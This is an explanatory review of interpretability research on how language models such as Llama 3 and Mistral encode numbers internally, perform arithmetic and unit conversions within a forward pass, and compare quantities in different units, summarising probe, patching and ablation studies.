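Llama 3 8B's addition errors suggest that it represents the individual digits of a number. If it had only an approximate size to work with, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that, on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of the model's wrong answers were instead off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Llama 3 8B writes a total below 1,000 as one token, so these mistakes can't come from writing the digits one at a time.

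A slip in carrying would also produce an error of 10 or 100, but Levy and Geva ran another test that involves no carrying, in which Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens did and 92% when the hundreds did. If the model used only approximate sizes, it should find 121 and 921 much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122. Errors that are close in digits but far in value therefore suggest that the model handles digits separately. GPT-4 made the same kind of error when it converted 842 °C to 1517.6 instead of 1547.6. Such errors also occur in plain sums, so they don't need an explanation specific to temperature.

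Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit. The probes place the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0. On new numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases mostly failed, except in base 5 (67% and 72%). A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle was right at most 1% of the time. How a model splits numbers into tokens doesn't explain the result, because Mistral 7B, unlike Llama 3 8B, uses one token per digit.

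To check whether the model uses this code, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the hidden state that encodes one digit. This is half a turn around the circle, so the 7 should become a 2 and the answer should be 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable change based on a linear probe for the number's size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit code clearly affects the answer, but the low rate of exact matches means the model may also use other codes that the intervention didn't change.

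Zhu and colleagues found further evidence for this with activation patching. While Mistral-7B added 5678 and 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the digit 6 with one from a run where the first number was 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the patch had changed only the value of that digit.

A clock face for the units digit is a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, and waves with other periods can supply the remaining digits. A wave of period 10 puts 8, 68 and 368 at the same point, one of period 100 separates 8 from 68, and one of period 1,000 separates 68 from 368. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, examined eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found such waves in their embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer.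 The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models.

Štefánik and colleagues also built a probe that assumes a wave-like code. In most of their tests, which covered many layers of six models, the probe recovered the exact value of numbers it had not seen in training with over 90% accuracy. The texts were maths problems, dates, medical codes and recipes, with the original numbers replaced by random whole numbers. A number next to a unit in a recipe therefore seems to keep much the same code as one in a sum. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) describes these codes as almost perfectly universal across model families and reports that strengthening the waves can reduce arithmetic errors.

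These digit and wave experiments left out decimals, which conversions usually involve, but they did cover long numbers that take up several tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the state at the last token also held the value of the token before it, which the probe read with 99% accuracy, but it held almost nothing about the fifth token back.

Size, digit and wave codes can coexist. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so size can lie along one direction while the digits occupy others. In AlQuabeh and colleagues' experiment, the main direction accounted for only 31 to 60% of the variation between numbers. Zhu and colleagues' size probe and Levy and Geva's digit probes both worked on Mistral 7B, but neither would have detected what the other did. Some codes also combine size with position in a cycle. Štefánik and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that models place numbers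 on a helix and can add them by trigonometric operations. The height along the helix gives a number's size, and the angle gives its position in the cycle.

### Readable sizes and wrong answers

Scientific notation resembles a unit because both require the reader to combine a number with a multiplier. Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580 is like comparing 5.7 hectometres with 580 metres. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on comparisons between a number in scientific notation and one written out.

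Linear probes were first trained to predict the logarithm of each number, using both notations. The best probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of about 2.3% and accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithm. The number of digits alone would account for about 98.8%, so the probe used more than length. But a probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, accounting for 56% of the variation in one case and 34% in the reverse case. The model's states thus contain a direction that gives the size in both notations, but a probe finds it only when trained on both. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was about 19%.

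Ranking two numbers by subtracting one predicted size from the other worked no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe on the hidden state at the end of the question to classify which number was larger. It was right on 93.5 to 98.9% of the test pairs. The models themselves, given one worked example in the prompt, got only 50 to 70% right, where guessing would score 50%. The table gives all the accuracies in percent.

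| Model | Answers with one example | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
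| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Comparing the probe with the models' answers gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs while the models were given one example. Some models were apparently not doing the task. Llama-2-7B, for instance, always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, whichever position that was. After ordinary fine-tuning on the probe's training pairs, the models averaged 91.6%, which closed most of the gap.

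The last column shows the results of adding the probe's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to the training objective. Training then also favoured hidden states from which the probe could read the ranking. This raised the average by 3.2 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Six models improved and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Adding a loss for the size predictions didn't help, perhaps because those predictions were already accurate on this data.

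The gain is some evidence that better internal representations of numbers lead to better answers, but Yuchi and colleagues did not change any hidden states while a model was answering. Cacioli did this in a different comparison task, with pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Moving the hidden state along the size direction at layer 5 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the size direction had hardly more effect than a random one. Changing a number's representation evidently does not always affect the answer at the layer where a probe recovers the number best.

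The larger GPT-4.1 answered 94% of Yuchi and colleagues' questions correctly, and was especially likely to be wrong when the two numbers were close. Levy and Geva saw digit-like errors instead. Perhaps a model can compare digits when two numbers are in the same format, but has to rely more on approximate size when they are not. Quantities in different units would then be hard to compare too.

### Units

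Yuchi and colleagues left units for later work. Cacioli tested 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 lengths, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, each in a unit people would normally use. The distances between hidden states again followed logarithms, this time of the actual durations and lengths. Because larger quantities also came with larger units, this pattern could reflect a common scale for all units of time and another for all units of length, or much of it could come from a code for the typical size of a second, a minute or an hour.

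A further check gave evidence against a common scale across units. Equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar hidden states than different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli concludes that the representation depends on how a quantity is written and doesn't abstract across units, but gives no figures for this check. The study plan called for a follow-up with every quantity in a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did not run it.

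The check is also stricter than it seems. Cacioli took the hidden state at the last token of each expression, which in "120 seconds" is the unit. Two durations in seconds share that word, so their states would be similar even if one direction among thousands encoded duration on a common scale. Yuchi and colleagues found such a direction for two notations that look quite different. A fairer test would be to train a probe to predict the logarithm of a length in metres from expressions in several units, then try it on a unit left out of the training. The probe could succeed only if the model encoded that unit's scale in the same way as the others.

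The models' answers do suggest that units make comparisons harder. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 99.9% of comparisons between plain numbers but only about 48% of comparisons between durations and 50% between distances, which is no better than chance. Mistral-7B-Instruct also did no better than chance on durations and distances, but the same was true for plain numbers such as 47 and 83, so units can't explain its errors. Sasaki and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the scale of units matters. They shifted a model's answers by changing the part of its hidden states that encodes the difference in scale between two units.

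### What each code would make easy

The mathematics of these codes has some implications for how a model could do conversions, but these are deductions rather than findings about any actual model.

On a logarithmic scale, a proportional conversion is a constant shift:

log(1.609 × miles) = log(miles) + 0.207

A model could therefore convert any distance approximately by adding the same vector to its hidden state, without multiplying. For an affine conversion, the shift is not constant, as the table shows.

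| Conversion | Change in the base-10 logarithm | Change in the digits |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres to metres | +3 for every distance | None, but each moves three places |
| Miles to kilometres | +0.207 for every distance | Any digit can change |
| Celsius to kelvin | +1.45 at 10 °C, +0.57 at 100 °C | Those of 273.15 added, with carrying |
| Celsius to Fahrenheit | +0.70 at 10 °C, +0.33 at 100 °C | Any digit can change |

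For very high temperatures the offset of 32 hardly matters, and the shift for Fahrenheit approaches 0.255, the logarithm of 1.8. A model that always used this shift would be nearly right at furnace temperatures but badly wrong at everyday ones. It would convert 20 °C to 36 °F instead of 68 °F because it leaves out the offset. Zero and negative temperatures have no logarithm, so the model would need another way to represent them.

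Even where the shift is constant, an approximate size isn't enough to produce exact digits. To write 41.8 rather than 41.7 or 41.9, a model's estimate must be within about 0.12%. With an error of 2.3%, like the Mistral-7B probe's, the result could be anything from 40.9 to 42.8, which covers 20 possible one-decimal answers. The model's internal representation may be more precise than a linear probe can show, but it would have to be about twenty times more precise to determine the last digit. An approximate size is better suited to banded conversions, where precision matters only near a threshold.

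Waves suit addition better than multiplication, the reverse of a logarithmic code. Adding a fixed number turns each wave by a fixed angle, whatever the starting number. Adding 32 turns the period-10 wave by 72 degrees and the period-100 wave by about 115 degrees. Multiplying by 1.8 is harder because the last digit of the input doesn't determine the last digit of the result. The numbers 5 and 15 have the same last digit, but multiplying them by 1.8 gives 9 and 27. If a model converted Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying in a logarithmic code and adding 32 with waves, it would have to transfer the intermediate product from one code to the other without losing its exact digits.

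### Reading a result before the model writes it

If a model computes a conversion internally, a probe might find the converted value before the model writes it. Zhu and colleagues did this for addition, training a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question to read the approximate size of the sum the model was about to give. When they shifted the hidden states at layers 14 to 19 toward larger sums, the model wrote a larger number 73% of the time. A proportional conversion on a logarithmic scale would need a similar shift, but by a precise amount, and Zhu and colleagues checked only that the answer grew.

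Štefánik and colleagues used probes to look for exact arithmetic results in the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B. When the model added or subtracted correctly, the probes found the result with close to 100% accuracy. When the model went on to write a wrong answer, the probes still found the right one in 56.8% of subtraction errors, 26.3% of multiplication errors and 94.4% of division errors.

They traced these losses to particular layers. In division, layer 5 turned a correct result from the previous layer into a wrong one in over 10% of all cases. Removing any one of the three worst layers for division cut errors by 27 to 64%. Removing layers helped less with multiplication, where only one of three removals raised accuracy, from 90.4% to 92.9%. The removals are better evidence than the 94.4%, because a probe applied at many layers has many chances to hit the right number. These results come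 from one small model, but they mean a wrong conversion would not prove that the model had failed to compute the right one.

A similar probe could test whether the model represents 110.66 after the prompt "43.7 °C in Fahrenheit is". A linear probe for the size of the result would show little, because the probe itself could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A probe for the digits of the result is a stricter test, since a linear probe can't compute the last digit of 110.66 from the size of 43.7.

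Probing for waves could still mislead researchers in two ways, however. A wave that repeats every 10 degrees Fahrenheit repeats every 5.56 degrees Celsius, and a hidden state with waves of many periods might contain that one even if the model had not converted anything. Also, adding 32 only turns each wave by a fixed angle, which a linear probe can undo, so the probe's success would not show whether the model had computed only the product, 78.66, or the final answer, 110.66. As with size probes, the remedy is to mix several conversions in one data set, but here the offsets have to vary as well as the factors. Everyday scales offer few different offsets, so researchers would have to invent some and state them in the prompt.

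## How does a model recall the conversion factor and do the arithmetic?

To convert 30 °C to Fahrenheit by the schoolbook rule, a model has to recall the constants 1.8 and 32, multiply 30 by 1.8 to get 54, add 32 to get 86, and write "86". A proportional conversion needs no addition. Researchers have studied recall, multiplication and addition inside models, but they used facts about people instead of conversion factors, and bare numbers instead of temperatures, so their results apply to conversions only by analogy.

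### Recalling the constants

Most research on recall uses prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account, in which attention in the early layers first gathers the parts of the name at its last token. Early MLPs then add facts about the person to that token's hidden state. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the requested fact, in this case "German".

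A conversion factor fits this account less well because it belongs to a pair of units. "Miles" alone doesn't determine 1.609, since converting to metres would need 1,609. In these models a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so in "26 miles in kilometres is" the model can't combine the two units before it reaches "kilometres". Hochman and colleagues cite work showing that when the words that determine what to recall come late in a prompt, recall can also happen at those later tokens and in deeper layers. Recall in deeper layers would leave fewer layers for the arithmetic.

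In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied the similar problem of how a model finds an athlete's sport from a two-word name. The model needs both words, since you can't infer a Michael Duncan's sport from the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball. The team found that five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, could do this lookup with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

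The experiments ruled out the simplest explanation, which is that each neuron recognises certain names and adds everything the model knows about those people in one step. Cutting the connections between the MLPs damaged the lookup, so some MLPs were using the output of others. Different facts about Michael Jordan also depended on mostly different neurons. The team wrote that it had mostly failed to work out what the five MLPs do instead.

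Hochman and colleagues tested which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. In one example, they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the hidden state of "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". They then tried to skip earlier layers, filling the gaps with states from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. For most facts, the models needed several layers, often with unneeded ones in between, and finished recalling the fact by the early or middle part of the network. A second set of layers could also produce the answer for most facts, but it included more layers and extended deeper into the network.

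This redundancy makes it harder to find where a model stores 1.8, because ablating one layer might leave the factor intact. Editing is no simpler, since edits to a fact often work best in different layers from those where other methods locate it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a necessary stage of the computation, wherever the fact is stored.

Researchers have better evidence for roughly where a model recalls a fact than for how it does so. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the name and one in the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. But the components involved differ by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLPs sharply reduces recall in GPT and Llama models, while in Qwen and DeepSeek models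 blocking early attention layers also sharply reduces it. None of these experiments required the model to recall a numerical constant and then calculate with it.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a range that includes 54 + 32. They describe the hidden state of a number *a* as a helix, built from the number itself and four pairs of waves:

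a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of waves places a number on a clock face with period T. On the period-10 clock, 54 is at 144 degrees and 32 is at 72 degrees. Adding the angles gives 216 degrees, the position of 6, which is the last digit of 54 + 32 = 86. On the period-100 clock, the two numbers are at 194.4 and 115.2 degrees, which add up to 309.6 degrees, the position of 86. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers.

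They traced the addition in most detail in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine these into the sum's helix, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. To test this, they replaced the hidden state at the last token with one reconstructed from the nine numbers that describe the sum's helix. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than a general-purpose summary that used 27 numbers.

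Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs perform the rotation using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation. The sum's helix also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They say the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

### Addition by many small cues

Nikankin and colleagues proposed the best-known alternative, a bag of heuristics. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which include two of the three models in the Clock study and a close relative of the third. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand or a result within a certain range.

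Some of the neurons respond to both operands and directly raise the scores of suitable answers. Others respond to one operand and pass on a property that later layers use. To test whether these heuristics work together, the researchers silenced only the neurons whose patterns matched each prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons with other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined, starting from when the model could first do arithmetic well. The heuristics therefore don't seem to be an early method that a cleaner algorithm later replaced.

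### One addition module for numbers, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller set of neurons that matters for addition. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. They had expected it to move around a circle of twelve months.

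The researchers searched for a few directions in the hidden state that represent one quantity, such as the starting month, and patched only those directions from one prompt into another. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% success. Just after it, their success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could change the result instead. The model evidently combines the starting month and the number of months in layer 18. The researchers found much the same pattern for plain sums, weekdays and hours.

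Plain addition depends mostly on just 28 neurons in that layer, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while doing the same to all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period.

The team worked with Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the groups in terms of remainders. For 54 + 32, the period-5 group adds the remainders 4 and 2 to get 6, which leaves 1 after division by 5. The period-10 group adds 4 and 2 to get 6, and the period-2 group adds 0 and 0 to get 0. The remainders 1, 6 and 0 fit 86, but they also fit 76 and 96, which the groups with longer periods rule out.

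The clearest evidence comes from patching between tasks, in which the researchers copied the model's result for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching them in produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers by rotating the clocks directly, though they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal. Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The study covers only addition in a single model, and it doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

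### Do the accounts contradict one another?

The heuristics and procedure accounts largely describe the same machinery at different levels. One neuron that Feucht and colleagues found is active when two even numbers are added, so that the sum must be even. It would count as a heuristic under Nikankin and colleagues' method, since it responds to a simple pattern and favours a broad set of answers. It also supplies the module with the period-2 part of the sum, which is whether the sum is odd or even. Whether one calls the result a bag of heuristics or a procedure depends partly on whether one looks at individual neurons or their combined effect.

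The three studies disagree about how organised the neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated cues, whereas the other two studies find groups that together specify a sum. The transfer to months and hours supports the organised account, because there is no reason to expect a cue learned for pairs of written numbers to work for "six months after August". But this evidence comes from layer 18, and the bag of heuristics covers sixteen layers. The later layers may translate a finished sum into an answer, as they appear to do in GPT-J, and a looser collection of cues might be enough for that.

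In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) uses probes of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to argue that the model does addition in stages. The probes could detect the form of the question first, then column sums and carries, then the digits of the result, and finally the next token. They could detect carries from about layer 14 and did so almost perfectly by layer 19, but their accuracy on the result's digits peaked only after layer 28. Yan doesn't claim that one stage causes the next.

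The carry result needs particular caution because a linear probe can work out the carry itself if it can read both numbers' last digits as magnitudes. The rise around layer 14 may partly reflect the operands reaching the last token, which happens at about that depth in Llama 3.1 8B. The Clock doesn't need a carry for 54 + 32 because its period-100 wave covers both digits at once.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses interventions and reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. The units circuit could overlap with the period-10 neurons. Anthropic's study of how a model adds 36 and 59 likewise found that the model computes the last digit of the sum separately from its approximate size. These studies examine a handful of models, mostly ones that read a number like 54 as a single token. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both warn that models which read one digit at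 a time may work differently.

### Multiplication

In one test that resembles a proportional conversion, Kantamneni and Tegmark had GPT-J multiply even numbers by 1.5 and replaced the input number's hidden state with a reconstruction. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score at the best layer, compared with patching in the actual state. The reconstruction in the third column uses the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most, without assuming a helix.

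| Task | Actual state | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix accounts for about 95% of the effect when GPT-J subtracts 23, which resembles adding the 32 in a temperature conversion. When the model multiplies by 1.5, the helix accounts for only 66%, less than the nine main directions do. So GPT-J apparently uses something about the input number that the helix leaves out. A logarithmic code for size is an obvious candidate, but the experiment didn't test for one. The experiment also examined only the input, so it doesn't show how the model produces the product.

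Nikankin and colleagues studied four arithmetic operations, including multiplication, and found heuristic neurons for multiplication too. About 45% of each operation's most important neurons were unique to it. The operands and results were whole numbers up to 1,000. That range includes 30 × 18 = 540, which is 30 × 1.8 without the decimal point, but not 437 × 18 = 7,866, the equivalent step for 43.7 °C.

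However, a model may represent a product in nearly the same form as a sum. Yan trained a probe to read the hundreds digit of sums, and at its best layer it also read that digit correctly for about 80% of products. If the two forms match early enough in the network, an addition module could take a product as its input.

Larger products are difficult because their digits depend on one another. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the usual method as follows, counting digits from the right and starting at 0:

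s_k = sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k

digit k = the last digit of s_k + the previous carry

new carry = (s_k + the previous carry) ÷ 10, rounded down

For 437 × 18, this gives:

| Digit from the right | Digit products | With the carry | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×8 = 56 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3×8 + 7×1 = 31 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4×8 + 3×1 = 35 | 38 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 4×1 = 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

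437 × 18 is 7,866, so 43.7 × 1.8 is 78.66. A model writes the 7 first, but that digit would be a 4 without the carry from the right. Before it writes anything, the model has to account for the carry, or at least estimate the product closely enough to get the first digit right.

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1% accuracy, even with 12 layers. They then trained a two-layer model on examples with written intermediate steps and gradually removed the steps. This model reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps.

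Bai and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned to multiply multi-digit numbers perfectly. Its first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieves the information it needs. A linear probe could read the running total (the sum of the digit products for one position in the answer, plus the previous carry) far more accurately in this model than in one with ordinary training, which learned the outer digits of the answer but never the middle ones. When they trained another model to make the running total readable, it also learned to multiply perfectly. A transformer can therefore carry out multi-digit multiplication internally, but ordinary training may not teach it to.

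How numbers are written also affects accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) raised accuracy on the same task from 1% to 89% by putting a space between digits, without any written steps in training. Their model represents the carry as an angle, and patching the state at one of the spaces transferred the carry from another problem in up to 84% of cases, a figure reached in one middle column of the best model. In other columns, the model first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and 321 parameters are enough.

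Conversions are often easier than these tests because many conversion factors have few digits. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks multiplication by a single digit into digit products and carries, and finds that a transformer learns each digit of the answer semi-independently. But all these models learned arithmetic from specially prepared data, and Bai and colleagues wrote every number with its last digit first. These studies show what a transformer can do, but a general language model learns to calculate 30 × 1.8 from ordinary text.

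### Several steps in one forward pass

Within one forward pass, each step has to finish in an earlier layer than the step that uses its result. The model can work at several tokens in parallel, as Bai and colleagues' model does with its stored products. This lets it do more separate calculations, but it doesn't provide more layers for calculations that depend on each other.

On month questions, Llama 3.1 8B can carry out a short chain of steps without writing any of the numbers. To find the month six months after August, it has to turn August into 8, add 6 and turn 14 into February. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it was right on 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions, compared with 95% for plain addition. The hour questions, such as what time it is four hours after 13:00, are equivalent to time-zone conversions with the offset given.

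When the model gave the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues checked whether the addition or the conversion back to a month had failed. For "twenty months after October", they patched the result into an ordinary sum to see whether the model had reached 30. Across the wrongly answered month questions, 63% of these patches produced the correct sum, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result back to a month. A model could likewise give a wrong Fahrenheit value after getting the earlier steps right.

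In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. Without written steps, the models failed if both facts were invented but could succeed if one was a real fact they already knew. The first result suggests that teaching a model an invented unit and an invented factor might not be enough for it to use them together in a direct answer. The second gives more reason to expect that a model can combine what it knows about real units.

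Such tests have to exclude answers that the model could recall directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training. This rule would also exclude common temperatures such as 30 °C, which may have appeared in training alongside their Fahrenheit equivalents.

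Models can also fail when they know every fact they need. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines such failures in questions of two to four steps and casts doubt on the common assumption that models compute successive steps in successive layers. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) explains part of the problem with basic probability. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The table applies that rule to two illustrative success rates.

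| Success rate per step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

Accumulated error can't fully explain the failures, though. Bui and colleagues' large models handled the steps of a conversion well as separate questions, but not when they had to answer directly. If the steps had been as reliable in a direct answer as they were separately, the direct answers would have been nearly as good as the separate ones. Doing the steps in one pass made them less reliable, perhaps because of the limited number of layers.

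### From 30 °C to 86 °F

The table sets out the closest evidence for each step in models trained on ordinary text, and what the experiments didn't cover.

| Step | Closest evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 1.8 and 32 | Patching locates facts about people in early and middle layers | Numerical constants for pairs of units |
| 30 × 1.8 = 54 | Heuristic neurons for whole-number products, and the 1.5 test in GPT-J | Multiplication by 1.8, and how the model forms the product |
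| 54 + 32 = 86 | Ablation and patching of sums in the same range | A 54 that the model has calculated itself |
| Write "86" | Late MLPs in GPT-J turn the sum into an answer | Answers with decimals |

There is direct evidence only for the addition, and only when both numbers come from the prompt or, as with August, from a familiar association. Even for the addition, the order of the layers raises a problem for temperatures. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues' probe could read arithmetic results only from layer 16 on. If 54 also appears at about that depth, there would be very few layers in which to pass it to the addition module in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

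The model could avoid this by multiplying earlier, at the token for the number or the unit. It could also add 32 in a later layer without the module, by rotating each clock by a fixed angle. Or it might never represent 54, because 30 °C is common enough that the model may have stored 86 °F as a fact about it, much as it stores Angela Merkel's mother tongue. Ablating the 28 neurons while the model converts temperatures would show whether it uses the module, but Feucht and colleagues tested them only on sums, months, weekdays and hours.

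## Does a model convert to a common unit before comparing two quantities?

Sasaki and colleagues examined how language models answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They believe theirs is the first study of how models make such comparisons internally. The answer is one of the two quantities, so the model doesn't have to write a converted value. It might still convert internally, using the method taught in school of changing 1.2 m to 120 cm and comparing 110 with 120.

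A model could also compare 110 cm with 1.2 m without converting either length. The first number is about 92 times the second (110 ÷ 1.2), but a metre is 100 times a centimetre, so 1.2 m is longer. A third possibility is that the model uses a bag of heuristics, rough cues that favour the larger number and the larger unit. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that rough cues explain their models' answers better than exact conversion does. Their experiments are stronger evidence against conversion than for rough cues, because most of them don't distinguish rough cues from an exact comparison of ratios.

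The experiments used seven open-weight models, of which five were base models (Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and Olmo 3 7B and 32B) and two were versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions (4B and 8B). The five settings were metric length, imperial length, metric mass, a mixture of all eight metric and imperial length units, and a mixture of grams, kilograms, ounces and pounds. The numbers ran from 0.001 to just under 10,000, with three decimal places, and the models had to answer immediately.

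### The quantity margin

To measure how close a comparison is, Sasaki and colleagues define the quantity margin. In base-10 logarithms it is:

margin = log(left number) − log(right number) + log(left unit) − log(right unit)

The size of each unit is relative to a base unit, here the metre. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 2.04 − 0.08 = +1.96 and the units contribute −2 − 0 = −2. The margin is −0.04, and the minus sign means the right quantity is larger. A margin of 1 means the left quantity is ten times the right one, and a margin of 0.2 means it is 58% larger.

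The four terms can be grouped in two ways. A model that converts first would combine each number with its own unit, giving 1.10 m and 1.20 m, then subtract their logarithms. A model that compares ratios would combine the two numbers with each other (+1.96) and the two units with each other (−2), then add the results. Both groupings always give the right answer, so comparing ratios is as much a procedure as converting first.

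### Accuracy near the boundary

Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 groups by margin. In all seven models, accuracy was high for large margins and fell as the margin approached zero. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. Models usually did better when the prompt asked for the larger quantity rather than the smaller one, or spelled out "centimeter" instead of "cm", but accuracy always fell at margins near zero.

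A bag of heuristics would produce this pattern, because the cues conflict near the boundary, but so would a model that converts to a common unit with some noise. Suppose the converting model's estimate of the margin has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means misjudging the ratio of the two quantities by about a quarter. It would be right about 66% of the time at a margin of 0.04, 98% at 0.2 and almost always at 1.

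The researchers also sorted comparisons by number difference and unit difference, with 200 comparisons for each combination. The errors clustered where the two differences cancel, but this adds little because those are exactly the comparisons with a margin close to zero.

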